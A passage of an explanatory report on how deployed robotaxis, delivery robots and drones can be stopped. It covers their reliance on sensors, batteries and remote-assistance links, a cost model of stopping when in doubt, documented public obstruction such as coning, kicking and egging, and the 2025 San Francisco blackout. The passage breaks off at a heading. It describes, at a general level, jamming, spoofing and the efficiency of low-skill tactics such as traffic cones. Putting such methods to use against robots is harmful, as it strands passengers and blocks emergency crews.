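# How easily deployed robots can be stopped: interference with their sensors, power and connectivity, and how defenders respond

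## What a deployed robot depends on and why it stops when in doubt

Deployed robots work outside laboratories and fenced factory floors, among people who mostly don't know how they work. The four kinds that matter here are robotaxis (cars that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel), sidewalk delivery robots, drones, and humanoids (robots shaped roughly like a person). They are no longer rare. In February 2026, Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs robotaxis in several US cities, had about 3,000 vehicles giving more than 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control*.

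All of these machines need sensors to register their surroundings and a battery to move and compute. Most also need a radio link to the company that runs them, though some depend on it much more than others. Interfering with any of these will most likely make the machine stop, but whether just anyone can stop a particular robot this way depends on how long it can operate without what it has lost and what its software does after that.

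### One robotaxi, from sensor to wheel

Engineers usually describe a self-driving vehicle as a chain. Perception works out what is nearby, localization works out where the vehicle is, prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 121 papers on sensor attacks and used this one chain for cars, ground robots and drones alike. (They left out newer designs in which a single neural network does the whole job.)

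Waymo's current car design has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars with overlapping views, according to Waymo (2024). Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar does something similar with radio waves, also measures speed, and works better in rain and fog. Cameras provide information the other two cannot, such as the colour of a traffic light. The software combines the sensor data into one estimate, a step called sensor fusion, so that one sensor can check or outweigh another. Waymo (2026) describes built-in cleaning for the cameras, and lidar and radar that maintain perception when a camera's view is poor. This backup is only partial, because a car that has lost its forward cameras can still avoid a truck but cannot tell whether a traffic light is red.

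Waymo's robotaxis locate themselves by matching live sensor data against a map of the city made in advance, rather than relying solely on GPS. Two inertial units, which measure acceleration and rotation, track the car's motion and cross-check each other. Signals from GPS and other satellite positioning systems, known collectively as GNSS, are weak by the time they reach the ground, but a robotaxi of this kind can lose them for a while without much trouble.

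A Waymo car's planning and control happen in the car, so it can still steer if it loses the phone network. SiliconANGLE quotes two Waymo executives as writing that for real-time decisions the system "operates entirely onboard". The car does need power. Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026) notes that the computer runs off the vehicle's battery, which also turns the wheels in Waymo's all-electric fleet. A fleet manager can see a low charge coming and schedule around it. To guard against sudden electrical faults, Waymo fits independent power sources for each critical driving system.

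The network link matters mainly because it connects the robot to people. In remote assistance, people at a distance answer a robot's questions or suggest a path while its own software keeps driving. SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a driverless car that stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A person looking through the car's cameras recognises an empty bag and clears the car to proceed. Waymo has about 70 such people on duty at any time, or one for every 43 vehicles. That is enough because, as Waymo (2024) explained in its account of "phone-a-friend" assistance, the car goes on using whatever information it has while it waits and usually settles the matter before anyone replies. The staff would have much more trouble keeping up if several hundred cars sent requests in the same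 few minutes.

### One delivery robot

A sidewalk delivery robot, which carries food or parcels the last mile or so at about walking pace, uses a simpler version of the same chain. For ground robots in general, Zhang and colleagues describe a global position from GNSS or a map of free and occupied space, plus a local estimate from inertial units and wheel encoders, which count wheel turns. Cameras or lidar often sharpen the local estimate. The robot plans a path to a known goal and adjusts it when it meets obstacles.

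A delivery robot that relies on GNSS for its global position can cross a gap in the signal by counting wheel turns, but the error accumulates, so it can't do this indefinitely unless its cameras or lidar can recognise where it is. Its battery is also smaller than a car's. Daxbot, an Oregon start-up, built a model with a range of up to 10 miles at 4 mph, or up to two and a half hours of driving.

Some operators of delivery robots take direct control, rather than only giving advice, when a robot gets stuck at an obstacle. For road vehicles, SAE International calls this remote driving and distinguishes it strictly from remote assistance. If interference breaks the link, a robot that only receives advice can finish its manoeuvre, while one under live remote control loses its driver.

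### What forces a stop

A fail-safe system stops when a part fails, while a fail-operational system keeps working, perhaps with reduced ability. Deployed vehicles mix the two, and often the backup only has to last long enough to park. Waymo lists among its backups a secondary computer that brings the car to a safe stop if the primary fails. A more recent description, Waymo (2026), has two computers that normally share the full workload, and either can take over from the other. That is closer to a truly fail-operational system.

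All this machinery is designed to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) gives reasons for stopping that include mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system and departure from the conditions the system was built for. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) places widespread snow or ice on the road outside those conditions for its vehicles.

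A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term "minimal risk condition" ambiguous. The SAE definition covers both a car that has pulled onto the shoulder and one that has stopped in its lane. "Minimal" means the least risk available given what has failed, which may still be a fair amount.

What about losing the link? Early in 2026 seven companies, Aurora (2026) among them, answered questions on this from US Senator Edward Markey, and their answers differ:

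- Waymo wrote that its cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over.
- Motional brings the vehicle to a safe state, partly so that staff do not lose track of the fleet.
- Nuro also programs its vehicles to come to a safe state after a total loss of connectivity.
- Zoox wrote that its robotaxi can operate fully without the link, pulling over included.

None of the four put a time on it. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey took the answers as an admission that the cars depend on people, and criticized every company for refusing to disclose how often its staff step in. The companies maintain that the cars are safe without help. Both can be right, because a robotaxi that loses its link can probably stay safe long enough to park but is of limited use after that.

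Backups protect against failures that happen separately, but not against a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables many machines, or a system and its backup, at the same time. Waymo's four assistance centres can take over one another's work, but they could not help a car in a city whose mobile network had gone down. Similarly, heavy spray or dirt can degrade several sensors at once.

### Attackers and defenders

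Denial of service means making a robot stop or become unavailable without controlling what it does, while a hijack means making it do what the attacker chooses.

Attackers can jam or spoof signals. Jamming drowns out a signal so that the receiver cannot use it. Spoofing feeds a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. Designers plan for lost inputs, so jamming tends to cause denial of service at worst, while spoofing can cause denial of service or something worse.

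Hijacking a robot is much harder than stopping it. The attacker has to produce a particular error, sustain it, and get it past the rest of the processing chain. Zhang and colleagues stress that fooling a component does not guarantee vehicle-level harm, because the error matters only if it survives sensor fusion and the later stages and changes how the vehicle moves. An attacker who only wants to stop the robot can do so with almost any unresolved conflict between its sensors.

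The remote assistance link could give an attacker a way to hijack a robot, and companies have restricted it to different degrees. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its design prevents anyone, including outsiders, from remotely controlling steering, braking or acceleration. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph, with access protected by hardware-based authentication. All seven companies assured the senator that their software would reject dangerous advice. His office responded with a case from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker supplied incorrect information. The case didn't involve an attack, but it shows that bad advice can get through.

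People who might interfere with robots differ in skill, and three levels are enough for most purposes:

- A *bystander* has everyday objects and no technical knowledge. People in San Francisco have immobilised robotaxis with traffic cones.
- A *hobbyist* can run a tool that somebody else made, and could not have invented it.
- A *specialist* has a laboratory, studies a particular product and builds equipment to defeat it. Adaptive attacks, which their designers shape around knowledge of the defence, mostly start here.

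These levels describe people rather than attacks. Once a specialist packages a method as an app or a cheap gadget, a hobbyist can use it, so people may be able to repeat a laboratory result without a laboratory.

"Defender" can mean someone who protects robots from interference, such as a fleet operator or a manufacturer. It can also mean someone who wants to be able to stop a robot that has malfunctioned or that someone is misusing, such as a police officer facing a runaway car or soldiers under a hostile drone. The police officer could use a method that halts any robot, but the fleet operator would consider it a fault, so they will disagree about publishing it.

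Keeping quiet is security through obscurity, which relies on attackers not knowing how a system works or where it is weak. The usual alternative is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and the public after a repair or a deadline. An authenticated stop, a stop function that responds only to people or devices whose authority it can verify, might satisfy both sorts of defender.

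### Why cautious machines are easy to stop

A little arithmetic explains most of it. Suppose a robot has a choice between proceeding and stopping. If it proceeds, there is a probability *p* of harm, and the harm costs *H*. If it stops, the delay costs *S*. Proceeding has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, so the robot should stop when *p* × *H* is greater than *S*, which is the same as

*p* > *S* / *H*.

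Suppose, for illustration, that a serious injury (*H*) is 10,000 times as bad as a few minutes of delay (*S*). The threshold for stopping is then 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. A robot that is 99.9% sure the thing ahead is harmless still has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which is ten times the threshold, so it should stop.

A bystander can therefore stop the robot easily. An odd object in the road, such as a bag, can raise *p* from almost zero to slightly more than one in ten thousand, which is enough to stop the robot even though the bag is still very unlikely to be a child. Raising the threshold would make the robot harder to stop but also more likely to hit people, so designers have good reason to leave it low.

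They have better options than that. One is sharper perception, which lowers *p* for harmless things. Another is to give the robot a third choice besides proceeding and stopping, such as going around. Motional reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual static obstacles, and that advances in lane changing and avoidance have cut the share to about 6%. These are the company's own figures, and they are shares of remote interactions rather than rates per mile, but they suggest that how easily an object can stall a robotaxi can change.

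The model's main defect is the assumption that stopping is safe. Suppose that stopping in place has a probability *q* of causing a harm as large as *H*. The robot should then stop only when *p* > *S* / *H* + *q*. With the same illustrative numbers and a *q* of 0.1%, which might represent a halt in a fast lane, the threshold rises from 0.01% to 0.11%. Waymo has built a tool for roughly this situation that lets trained staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

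A stopped robotaxi can also hinder people other than its passengers. During the police response to a shooting in Austin in March 2026, an officer had to get into a robotaxi and drive it into a parking garage. It took the officer about 30 seconds to get in and nearly a minute more to disengage the system and move the car, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). *S* also increases when many cars stall at once, because they can block streets rather than just being a nuisance, as in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

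Stopping when in doubt suits drones least. A multirotor drone has to keep working to stay where it is, while a stopped car can simply stay stopped. Zhang and colleagues give 400 corrections a second as a typical rate for the controllers that keep a drone stable, which leaves 2.5 milliseconds for each. Cutting the motors would drop the drone on whatever is underneath, so its fallback has to be a hover, a flight home or a controlled landing, all of which use battery charge and need at least some working sensors.

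## Reports and field studies of people obstructing robots in public

Evidence on how untrained people stop robots comes mostly from newspapers, police reports and the companies that own the robots. In these accounts, "vandalism" often covers very different acts, so it helps to sort the acts by what it takes to get the robot moving again.

*Obstruction* ends when the person leaves, as when someone stands in front of a delivery robot and it carries on once they walk off. *Disabling* lasts until somebody fixes it, for example by lifting a toppled robot back onto its wheels or changing a slashed tyre. *Destruction* means the robot needs a long repair or is written off.

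Obstruction depends more on the target being a robot than arson or tyre slashing does. People can also burn an ordinary taxi or slash its tyres, but someone who keeps standing in front of one has to deal with the driver.

### Robotaxis in Chandler, San Francisco and Denver

Waymo began testing self-driving vans in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, in 2017, and some residents soon turned on them. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Self-Driving Vans Were Attacked at Least 21 Times in 2018* relays police reports that The New York Times had gathered. People threw rocks, slashed the tyres of a van idling at an intersection and waved a handgun at another van's operator. One man drove his Jeep head-on at a van until it stopped abruptly. (The title's figure may cover more than 2018, since other accounts give about two dozen attacks over two years.)

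These vans carried a Waymo employee who could take over, so one that stopped for a troublemaker could presumably leave again soon afterwards. Waymo's main loss was testing time. But the harassment continued into 2020. The Truth About Cars' *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans* (2021) describes police reports of further incidents that year in Chandler and neighbouring Tempe.

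By 2023 Waymo and General Motors' Cruise were running cars in San Francisco with nobody inside to take over. That July Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group that campaigns against cars in general, began putting traffic cones on the hoods of empty driverless cars. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes a car that switched on its flashing orange lights and stopped. It would not move until someone removed the cone, so the tactic counts as disabling the car, although it did no damage and took hardly more skill than standing in the road.

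A reporter for Mission Local (2023) went out with the group on 8 July and watched it stop three cars that evening. Members had found that company crews could arrive within 10 minutes. On their best night that week they stopped about 10 vehicles, and they sometimes noticed they had stopped the same car more than once. They tried to avoid cars with passengers, but dark windows made this hard, and one car they targeted had an angry woman inside.

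Cruise said that the protests had little impact on its fleet, according to Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, and a rough estimate supports this. KQED reported about 100 Waymo cars on the road at any time and 300 Cruise cars at night. If ten of those 400 cars each lost half an hour, three times as long as the quickest rescue, the companies would lose 5 of 3,200 vehicle-hours in an eight-hour night, or about 0.16%. The disruption may matter more to people stuck behind a stopped car. San Francisco's transit agency declined to endorse anything that would add to the number of disabled cars, because they get in the way of buses and emergency crews.

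Neither company answered when NPR, whose report KQED carried, asked why the cones worked. Mission Local wrote that the cars treat cones as a sure sign of an emergency. Waymo's spokesperson said this was incorrect but gave no other explanation. Ziwen Wan, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, had found that ordinary objects could make driving software stop a car abruptly because its programmers had made it overly cautious. Wan worked with open-source material rather than either company's system, so applying this finding to the cones is an inference. Another possible explanation, also an inference, is that a car can steer around a cone on the road but not around one that moves with it.

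Whether cones still stop robotaxis depends on where people put them. Waymo opened its Denver service in September 2026, and by late November it had recorded about 30 incidents involving the same man. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that he would stop his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, set cones around the Waymo and throw eggs at it. The Corolla also blocked the Waymo, but he sometimes drove off and left the cars boxed in, which suggests that cones alone were enough to hold them, at least for a while. Nobody has published how long those cars remained stopped.

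It is less certain whether putting a cone on the hood still stops a robotaxi. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* (2024) still listed it among the things people did to robotaxis, but there seem to be no reports of it from 2025 or 2026. Waymo may have fixed the problem, or people may have lost interest.

Better perception might not have helped in Denver. The cars correctly detected the cones in front of them, and a human taxi driver would probably have stopped too. But the driver could then have got out and moved the cones, which a remote assistant can't do.

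Blocking an occupied car is worse because it also traps the passenger. In September 2024, men blocked a woman's robotaxi to try to get her phone number, The San Francisco Standard reported. The car's readiness to stop, which can seem to protect people outside it, kept her there. Waymo called such events "exceedingly rare" among hundreds of thousands of monthly trips. But a passenger in one of the Denver eggings told reporters that he had felt safe inside and doubted that the man had even noticed him, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*.

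Other attacks on robotaxis relied little on the cars' cautious driving. Waymo accused a San Francisco resident of slashing tyres on 19 of its cars over three days in June 2024, sometimes with passengers inside, and put the damage at nearly $22,000, or roughly $1,150 a car. A crowd in the city had destroyed an empty Waymo that February. It was unclear whether this was malice towards robotaxis or a celebration that got out of hand (Fortune, 2024). People burned Waymos in Los Angeles in June 2025 during protests over immigration raids (Fortune, 2025). The damaged cars had to be towed or scrapped, and the same could have happened to cars with drivers.

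### Security and delivery robots

People can do more to a sidewalk robot with their bare hands than to a car. In an early case, in 2017, an animal shelter in San Francisco used a Knightscope K5, a wheeled patrol robot, to watch its grounds. Homeless people nearby said the robot was harassing them. According to the shelter, someone covered it with a tarp, knocked it over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors.

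The shelter withdrew the robot that December. The city had threatened to fine the shelter for running the robot on public sidewalks without a permit, and bad press probably contributed to the decision too, though retellings often credit the vandals. The shelter could have removed a tarp or cleaned a sensor in minutes, but it would still have had the permit problem.

The best-documented cases of 2026 come from Philadelphia, where Uber Eats began using Avride delivery robots in March. Within weeks, someone had sat on one. On 28 March, 18 days after the launch (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), two people kicked another at the entrance to a parking garage, and the second kick toppled it. *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia* (Chebanenko, 2026) reports that the same two people eventually set it back on its wheels.

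The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) reports that a food delivery robot can do most tasks on its own except stand up. It describes a Los Angeles man who found one face down on the sidewalk and righted it, went to a film, and about three hours later came across a pedestrian kicking the same robot. A tipped robot therefore stays down until a passer-by or a company crew rights it, and operators don't publish how long that takes.

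Avride told Fox News that its robots usually stop and wait when someone interferes with them, then resume their route, and that most people move on within a minute or so.

Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired University of Pennsylvania professor, has stood in front of delivery robots whenever convenient since they arrived in Philadelphia, to protest against companies replacing human couriers. She estimates that she typically holds one up for 10 to 15 minutes, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. On 14 October 2026 somebody called the police, who ordered her several times to move and arrested her when she wouldn't. Hunt (2026), in *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months*, reports that she was cited for disorderly conduct and plans to contest the citation as a breach of her right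 to protest.

Pennsylvania law classifies delivery robots as pedestrians. Drivers must yield to them at crosswalks, but the robots must yield to people on foot. Infobae's *Bloquear robots que hacen domicilios puede llevarte a la cárcel* (2026) adds that operators can face fines of $25 to $1,000 for violations. The robot that waited a quarter of an hour for Marvin was therefore doing what the law required. According to police, her offence was ignoring officers' commands. It's not clear what, if anything, they could have charged her with if she had left when they first asked.

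The damage was often worse elsewhere. The Business Times reports that over the past year a crowd in Los Angeles surrounded and pounded a delivery robot, a man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge, and three men in Sacramento filmed themselves slamming one onto the pavement. Wilkins reports in *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism* that in Britain somebody sprayed "off our streets" on two robots in Sheffield, and two men in Leeds threw one into a bush. Graffiti does not necessarily stop a robot. Serve Robotics, one of the largest US operators, has cleaners remove it overnight.

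### How often it happens and what it costs

The most often cited rate of reported vandalism is 2% of deliveries, for Kiwibot, a start-up whose small delivery robots worked around the University of California's Berkeley campus. The figure seems to come from The Bold Italic's *Why Do I Want to Kick Those Cute Little Food-Delivery Robots?*, in which Kiwibot's chief executive, Felipe Chávez, said vandalism had been reported during about 1,600 of 80,000 deliveries. This is one executive's count, with no definition of vandalism and no breakdown by severity.

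Later retellings have embellished the story. Spider's Web's *Roboty z jedzeniem ofiarami agresji. Wandali nie obchodzi, że czekasz na kebsa* presents the 2% as the result of a trial that began in 2020, with each incident costing Kiwibot from several hundred to several thousand dollars. But the service was already running in 2018, when Daily Bruin's *Human interference with Kiwi bots may result in reduced service quality* reported about 100 robots on and around the campus after nearly two years of operation.

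Wilkins's claim that the cost of damage adds up quickly also looks doubtful. It is based on the 1,600 incidents and a price of $2,500 per robot. If every incident had destroyed a robot, Kiwibot would have lost $4 million worth of robots, 16 times its whole Berkeley fleet. Most of the incidents must have been far less serious, and many probably caused only a delay.

More recent figures are lower. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that trouble of this kind arose in less than 1% of 100,000 trips, according to Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026). *Robotics and Edge AI*, a page from NVIDIA, which supplies Serve's onboard computers, gives a completion rate of 99.8% over more than 100,000 deliveries since 2021. If the two figures cover roughly the same trips, no more than about 200 deliveries in 100,000 failed for any reason, including breakdowns, so interference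 must have ended very few. Both companies want robots to look dependable, and neither figure has had an outside audit.

Kashani and an operations manager at Serve's competitor Coco told Semafor that such incidents were not a notable cost. This is easy to believe of Serve, which lost more than $100 million last year on revenue of $2.7 million, because repairs to kicked robots would have to be very expensive to be noticeable next to a loss that large.

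Nobody publishes a comparable rate for robotaxis. Waymo's fleet covers about 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, but there is no public count of obstructions. A rough estimate is possible for Denver, where Waymo has a little over 100 cars. If those cars are as busy as Waymo's national fleet was in February, they give about 13,000 rides a week, so one man's 30 attacks in about twelve weeks come to around one for every 5,000 rides. This estimate leaves out anyone else who may have interfered with a Waymo in Denver.

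The cleaning cost of those attacks is uncertain. Jalopnik gives a total of about $2,000 so far. Cuthbertson's *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* gives $800 to $2,000 *per vehicle*, which would be $24,000 to $60,000 for 30 incidents. Jalopnik's total would be less than $70 per incident, which seems low for professional cleaning. It might cover only the seven incidents that Waymo took to the police, at nearly $290 each, but this is a guess.

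News coverage is a poor guide to how often people obstruct robots. The Sacramento video had nearly 2.5 million views, and the Philadelphia kicking is on record because it was filmed from a passing karaoke trolley. Roundups repeat a few clips like these, which can make attacks look more common than they are. But when someone blocks a robot for half a minute, the only record is in the company's own logs. A Philadelphia police spokesperson said officers won't know about an incident unless somebody reports it, and Serve says it very rarely calls the police.

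Fleets have also grown so fast that a rise in incidents may not mean that people's behavior has changed. Jacobs's *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate* puts Serve's fleet at roughly 2,000 robots. Serve had about 100 a year earlier. The Robot Report's *Serve Robotics has deployed 2,000+ delivery robots across the U.S* (2025) dates the 2,000-robot milestone to December 2025. If trips per robot and people's behavior stayed the same, Serve should expect about 20 times as many incidents as before.

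### Why people do it

The people in these reports give different reasons. Marvin objects to companies replacing couriers. The Chandler man with the Jeep said that a Waymo had nearly hit his 10-year-old son. The man with the handgun cited the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian whom an Uber test car killed in March 2018. The Denver egg-thrower hasn't explained himself, but his Corolla belongs to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing service that competes with Waymo. Jalopnik takes that competition as his motive, and it may be right.

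*Rage against robots* (Oravec, 2023) distinguishes attacks on a robot as an organisation's property from attacks on it as if it were an individual. Marvin's protest is the first kind. The man in Los Angeles who crouched to look a delivery robot in its LED eyes, told it "You suck" and kicked it seems to have been angry at the robot itself. The distinction has some practical use, because giving a robot a friendlier face might calm someone like him but can't do much about anger at Uber.

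Attention and likes on social media are a big motivator for people who interfere with robots, according to Billy Penn (2026), a Philadelphia news site. Others are curious. A robotics student told Daily Bruin that, in less than an hour on the Berkeley campus, they saw a cyclist slam into a Kiwibot to find out what would happen. It may take fairly little to get people to join in. When Lindsay Ouellette, a psychologist in Philadelphia who studies how people treat robots, asked college students what it would take for them to kick a delivery robot, one in five said they would consider aggression for $100. Because the question was hypothetical, the answers probably reflect attitudes more than the risk on any given street.

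*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) reports that children repeatedly got in the way of a humanoid robot in a Japanese shopping mall. Some insulted it, and a few kicked or punched it, even when it asked them to stop. The researchers used these observations to build a statistical model that estimated the risk of abuse from factors such as how long the children had been with the robot, how crowded the area was and whether adults were nearby.

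They then had the robot use the model to simulate how nearby pedestrians would move and estimate the risk of abuse along its possible routes. The robot left before abuse started, typically by heading towards adults. This reduced abuse in the mall, but the method relies on adults to deter it, and the Philadelphia cases give little reason to expect this. A delivery robot also has to reach an address, so it can't keep detouring towards adults.

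Knowledge alone may change how people behave around cautious machines. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to study a pedestrian and a car that meet at a crosswalk. A simplified version goes as follows. Let *r* be the probability that the car fails to yield, *C* the cost to the pedestrian of being hit, and *W* the cost of waiting. Stepping out is worthwhile when *r* × *C* < *W*, or

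*r* < *W* / *C*.

A pedestrian deciding whether to cross in front of a car can apply the same rule that the robot uses to decide whether to stop. To take illustrative numbers, if being hit is 10,000 times as bad as waiting, the pedestrian should cross only when *r*, the chance that the car fails to yield, is below 1 in 10,000. The pedestrian should therefore wait if one human driver in 1,000 is too drunk, distracted or aggressive to yield, but can cross if they know that a self-driving car fails to yield only once in 100,000 times. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to behave with impunity around such cars, which would slow the cars down in cities and might put people off using them.

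The model describes people who want to cross the road, but it extends easily to people who want to annoy a robotaxi company. Fear of being run over normally keeps people from standing in front of traffic. A car that reliably yields removes that fear, leaving only the time it takes to deter them. Marvin has to give up 15 minutes to delay one robot by 15 minutes, so blocking by hand is a poor way to disrupt a fleet of thousands. A cone is far more efficient, because placing it took seconds and the car then waited at least 10 minutes for a crew. Of the harmless methods in these reports, only the cone causes a delay much longer than the time spent causing it.

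### What might deter them

Operators of delivery robots have relied heavily on friendly design to discourage vandalism. Kashani said that vandalism and social acceptance were "very top of mind" when Serve designed its robots, which have round white eyes and human names. Kiwibots winked and displayed hearts at passers-by, but there were still 1,600 reports of vandalism against them. It is unclear whether the friendly displays reduced vandalism, because there were no plain-looking robots on the same streets for comparison.

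Kate Darling, who studies people's emotional ties to robots at MIT, suggested to The Bold Italic that lifelike features could encourage both abuse and help. Movement and faces lead people to perceive a robot as alive, and some may enjoy taking out their aggression on something that seems alive but can't feel. But people are perhaps more likely to help a likeable robot when it is lying on its side.

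A robot could go further and act hurt. Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University in the Netherlands ran experiments in which people could shorten a boring task by shaking a robot. Most had no trouble shaking a silent robot, but when it made pitiful sounds they tended to choose the boring task. Feigned distress therefore seems to work, at least in a laboratory and on people with no grudge. Wieringa objects that companies could use the same trick to manipulate customers, for example by selling a virtual pet that looks miserable until its owner pays to feed it. It would also be dishonest, because the robot would be making people feel guilty about pain that doesn't exist.

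An alarm that only draws attention raises fewer such worries. Coco's operations manager said that its robots' alarm "tends to deter tampering", but the company has published no figures. Starship's delivery robots, which operate in Britain and the United States, screech when somebody picks them up. An alarm seems most likely to work on a thief or a prankster who wants to go unnoticed, and less likely to deter Marvin, who wants people to come over and ask what she is doing.

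Cameras also deter only some people. The Bold Italic writer wanted to kick a Kiwibot but gave its cameras as one reason for never having done so. Cameras did not deter the men in Sacramento, who brought their own cameras. In Denver, police had photos and video of the man and had identified his car, but he had still carried out about 30 attacks.

Companies have been reluctant to act on footage of people interfering with their robots. Jalopnik reported that in Chandler, Waymo showed police a video of a car repeatedly swerving at one of its vans but wouldn't let them keep it, because the company worried about disruption to its testing. A Waymo spokeswoman denied that the company was avoiding charges for fear of bad publicity. Serve doesn't try to identify attackers unless there is danger.

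Waymo later became tougher, and in July 2024 it sued a person it accused of slashing the tyres of 19 of its cars and a Tesla owner it accused of ramming another. Dodds, in *Waymo sues alleged vandals who attacked its San Francisco robotaxis*, puts the total claim at about $271,000, most of it punitive. The alleged tyre-slasher also faced criminal charges and pleaded not guilty. It is hard to tell whether the lawsuits discouraged anyone else, but the San Francisco Standard described a rise in serious harassment that October.

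Obstruction is harder to prosecute because it often leaves no damage to show a court. The Denver District Attorney's Office first called the eggings a civil matter, on the grounds that there was no damage, but has since begun collecting evidence of possible damage. As of 3 December 2026, nobody had charged the man. Philadelphia police warn that people who damage delivery robots could face criminal charges, but Marvin hadn't damaged anything. After her arrest, she said she would keep blocking robots.

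## What outages reveal about dependence on power and networks

Marvin and the Denver egg-thrower could hold up only the robots within their reach. Between December 2025 and July 2026, three failures each stopped dozens or hundreds of robotaxis at once: a blackout in San Francisco, a fault in Wuhan, China, and a San Francisco traffic jam that outlasted some cars' batteries. Nobody has identified an attacker in any of them, but they serve as natural experiments in what happens when the cars lose something they depend on. Such failures are useful because researchers would not get permission to cause them, for example by cutting power to a third of a city's traffic lights. However, the companies hold most of the data and have released little of it.

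### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire damaged a San Francisco substation owned by the utility PG&E. According to the company's timeline, reported by Smart Cities Dive, the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power. That was nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went out along many main streets.

A robotaxi runs on its own battery, so the blackout did not stop any car directly. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, a car at a dark signal sometimes also sends a request for a person to confirm that it should go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time its cars crossed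 more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Some cars stood in the road while they waited, which made the congestion worse.

City officials later quantified the stoppages using data from Waymo. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 that lasted at least two minutes, or about one for every four or five dark signals that the cars crossed. Some cars must have stalled more than once, because Waymo had only about 1,000 in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The figure of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" in a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, therefore appears to be a mistake.

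Most of the stalled cars eventually moved without anyone going to them. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, about 4% of the stoppages, and police, firefighters or other first responders did so in at least two of those. According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

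Waymo runs a telephone hotline for first responders who need a car moved. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times that day and spent long periods on hold, 53 minutes in one case. Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge in requests that had delayed the cars. This was a common-mode failure, since the surge left cars waiting in the road and also tied up the line crews would use to get them moved.

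Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. The company wrote that it suspended service as officials were urging residents to stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that, after hearing of blocked emergency vehicles, he had phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the streets. The cars had been driving through the blackout for several hours before the suspension. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

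### Whether the mobile network failed too

Early coverage suggested a different cause. Axios wrote that the blackout had knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, and experts suspected that this had cut the cars off from Waymo's remote staff. The following July, SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) stated as fact that the cars couldn't reach a human.

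In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, offered three explanations, which he labelled speculation. The wireless links might have been down. The links might have worked, but the cars might have rejected the assistants' recommendations. Or Waymo might have received more requests than its staff could handle and sorted and assigned them badly.

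The evidence since then mostly favours an overload. Requests had to arrive before they could form a backlog, so many of the links must have been working. Waymo also directed its fleet to pull over and park, and then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, which would have been difficult if it couldn't reach them. A Waymo that loses its link is supposed to pull over, but videos from that day show cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking, which suggests they were waiting for a response. This evidence is weaker, because a car in a jammed street may not be able to pull over. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey made a related point, that the companies' assurances about lost links assume a car can get off the road without guidance.

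Lost cellular connections were probably a secondary cause at most. Some cars may well have lost their connection, though nobody has published a count. Waymo did not mention a cellular failure in its account, even though doing so could have shifted blame to the phone companies. Koopman thought that the cars' software had not failed either, and called the episode an "operational management failure" by a company that couldn't help so many cars at once.

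### How a backlog grows

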